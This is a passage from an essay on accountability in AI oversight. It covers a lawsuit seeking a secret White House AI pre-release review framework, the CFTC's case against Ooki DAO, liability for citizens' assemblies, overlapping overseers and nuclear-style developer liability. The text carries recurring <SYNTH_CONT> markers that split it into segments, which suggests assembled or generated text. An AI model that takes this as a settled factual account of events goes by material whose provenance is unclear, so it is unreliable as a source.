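In August, the non-profit Protect Democracy asked for the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release, and on September 1 it sued. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the White House's cyber office then declined to produce the key documents, The Information reports. The office had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31.

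The government cited three exemptions for the framework. They cover classified information, information that other laws protect, and internal or privileged discussions. American courts have held since the 1970s that officials can't use the third to hide a policy they have adopted. But if the framework is properly classified, the government doesn't need that exemption.

All this looks much more like executive discretion than expert oversight. The security agency's specialists may test models very well, but no outsider knows which result would stop a release, or whether a good result is enough to permit one. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained that the government had not hired the experts it needed and was running an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. In September, Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried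 to slow down, Austin writes. He may have had good reasons both for that threat and for stopping Anthropic in June, but no outsider can check whether he applied the same standard.

The administration acted quickly, and it may have been right about Fable. The Center for American Progress concedes that the intervention may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it worries about what a president could do with this power in secret, such as giving the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. It wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions on models, but with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

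That seems a better arrangement, and it needn't reveal how to attack anything. The government could publish its criteria and keep the test questions classified. A forum can also work in private. Since 1978 a special American court has reviewed secret requests for surveillance. It usually hears only the government's side, so an AI version would need to let the developer reply.

### Suing an organisation with no leader

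The opposite extreme is an organisation that nobody runs. In 2021 the founders of bZeroX, whose software let people trade cryptocurrency with borrowed money, handed control to the holders of a digital token. The new organisation, later called Ooki DAO, had no directors or office. One founder had told members that when regulators asked the project to comply, it would be unable to do anything because it would have given everything to the community.

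America's derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, sued Ooki DAO in September 2022 for running an unregistered trading business. It delivered the lawsuit through the help box on the DAO's website and a post on its online forum. A federal judge ruled that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, a legal category that includes ordinary clubs. He also ordered the regulator to serve the papers on the two founders, who held tokens. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, so the regulator won by default in June 2023. The judge imposed a penalty of about $644,000 and ordered the website to close.

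So a group can't escape the law just by having no leader. But the regulator counted only the token holders who had voted as members. One of its commissioners, Summer Mersinger, objected that someone who had voted on a harmless question could become liable while a large holder who never voted would not. Her objection matters for any system that depends on participation, because people will take part less if voting can cost them their savings.

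Victims of a theft got a similar result in another case. In 2021 a thief tricked one of the project's developers and stole about $55 million. Some users sued, and in 2023 a different judge let them argue that token holders were business partners, who can each be personally liable for the whole loss. Although no one had seemed responsible, this argument might make every token holder liable, including those who had nothing to do with the developer's mistake.

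### When an assembly gets it wrong

Suppose a citizens' assembly sets a limit on acceptable risk, and a model within that limit causes a disaster. The assembly has disbanded, voters can't remove its members, and threatening them with lawsuits would discourage others from serving. The experts can say they only answered questions. If the assembly's role was advisory, the minister who took its advice should answer for the decision, though she may say she was following the citizens, much as British ministers said they were following SAGE's science. That excuse is much stronger if the assembly's decision was binding.

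Ancient Athens filled most public offices by lot, and officials had to account for their conduct at the end of their one-year terms. Citizens who voted in the assembly did not have to account for their votes, but a speaker who persuaded them to pass an unlawful decree could face trial. In 406 BC the assembly had six victorious generals executed for failing to rescue shipwrecked sailors during a storm. It soon regretted this and ordered charges against the men who had misled it.

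An AI assembly could use a milder version of the Athenian rule, with penalties for a developer or expert who knowingly gives members false evidence. Honest mistakes should be exempt, or few experts would agree to speak. A legislature could also vote on the assembly's limit before it took effect, so that named politicians would have to defend it. That would take the final decision away from the citizens, which some supporters of assemblies would dislike.

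Courts can correct an assembly's decision without punishing its members. After a federal court threw out Michigan's districts around Detroit, the commissioners had to draw new ones, which were better for residents. No commissioner was punished for the original maps.

### More places to complain

Supporters of distributed governance reply that spreading authority gives people more places to object, so a person who gets nowhere with one body can try another. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want a system of overlapping checks and balances so that no single actor can dominate the rest.

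Having several bodies that can act independently often makes a remedy more likely. If four bodies each have an independent 30% chance of upholding a complaint, and any one of them can provide a remedy, the complaint has a 76% chance of success. California didn't need anyone else's permission to sue OpenAI. Regulators abroad grounded the 737 MAX without waiting for the FAA.

But these bodies could act alone, with their own powers. Many parts of a distributed system can't.

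| Overseer | Who can demand an explanation | What they can do about a bad decision |
|---|---|---|
| Expert agency created by law | Courts, Congress and the president | Cancel the decision, change the law or fire the agency's head |
| US voluntary framework | Mainly the president | Fire officials or change the framework |
| Auditor registered in California | The developer and the state | Hire a different auditor, or remove the registration |
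| Industry standards body | The companies that fund it | Change its rules or stop paying |
| Citizens' assembly | Usually nobody | Ignore its advice, or overturn a binding decision in court |

According to Austin, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building an industry standards body to coordinate testing and incident reporting, with no public regulator to back it. Someone harmed by a model could complain to this body but couldn't force it to act. They might then turn to the auditor, which checked only what the developer showed it, and to the insurer, which relied on the audit. Each could truthfully say the mistake was someone else's. The companies' Joint Commitment contains no penalties, so it wouldn't help either.

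Sharing the blame can also make overseers less careful. Suppose a thorough test costs $1 million and makes a disaster 10 percentage points less likely. If a single overseer would pay a $20 million penalty after a disaster, running the test lowers its expected penalty by $2 million. If four overseers would split the penalty equally, the test lowers each one's expected penalty by only $500,000, so none has a financial reason to run it alone.

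Nuclear law avoids some of this by specifying in advance who will pay. Under Japanese law, TEPCO alone was liable to the victims of Fukushima, regardless of who designed or built the reactors, so the victims didn't have to work out who was to blame. TEPCO has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, with a great deal of government-backed finance. Some victims also sued the state, but Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state owed them nothing because stricter regulation probably would not have prevented the accident.

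A similar law for AI could make the developer pay the victims first. TEPCO can recover money from a supplier only if the supplier caused the damage on purpose, which gives suppliers little reason to be careful. An AI law could instead let the developer recover a share from any auditor or business customer whose carelessness contributed to the harm.
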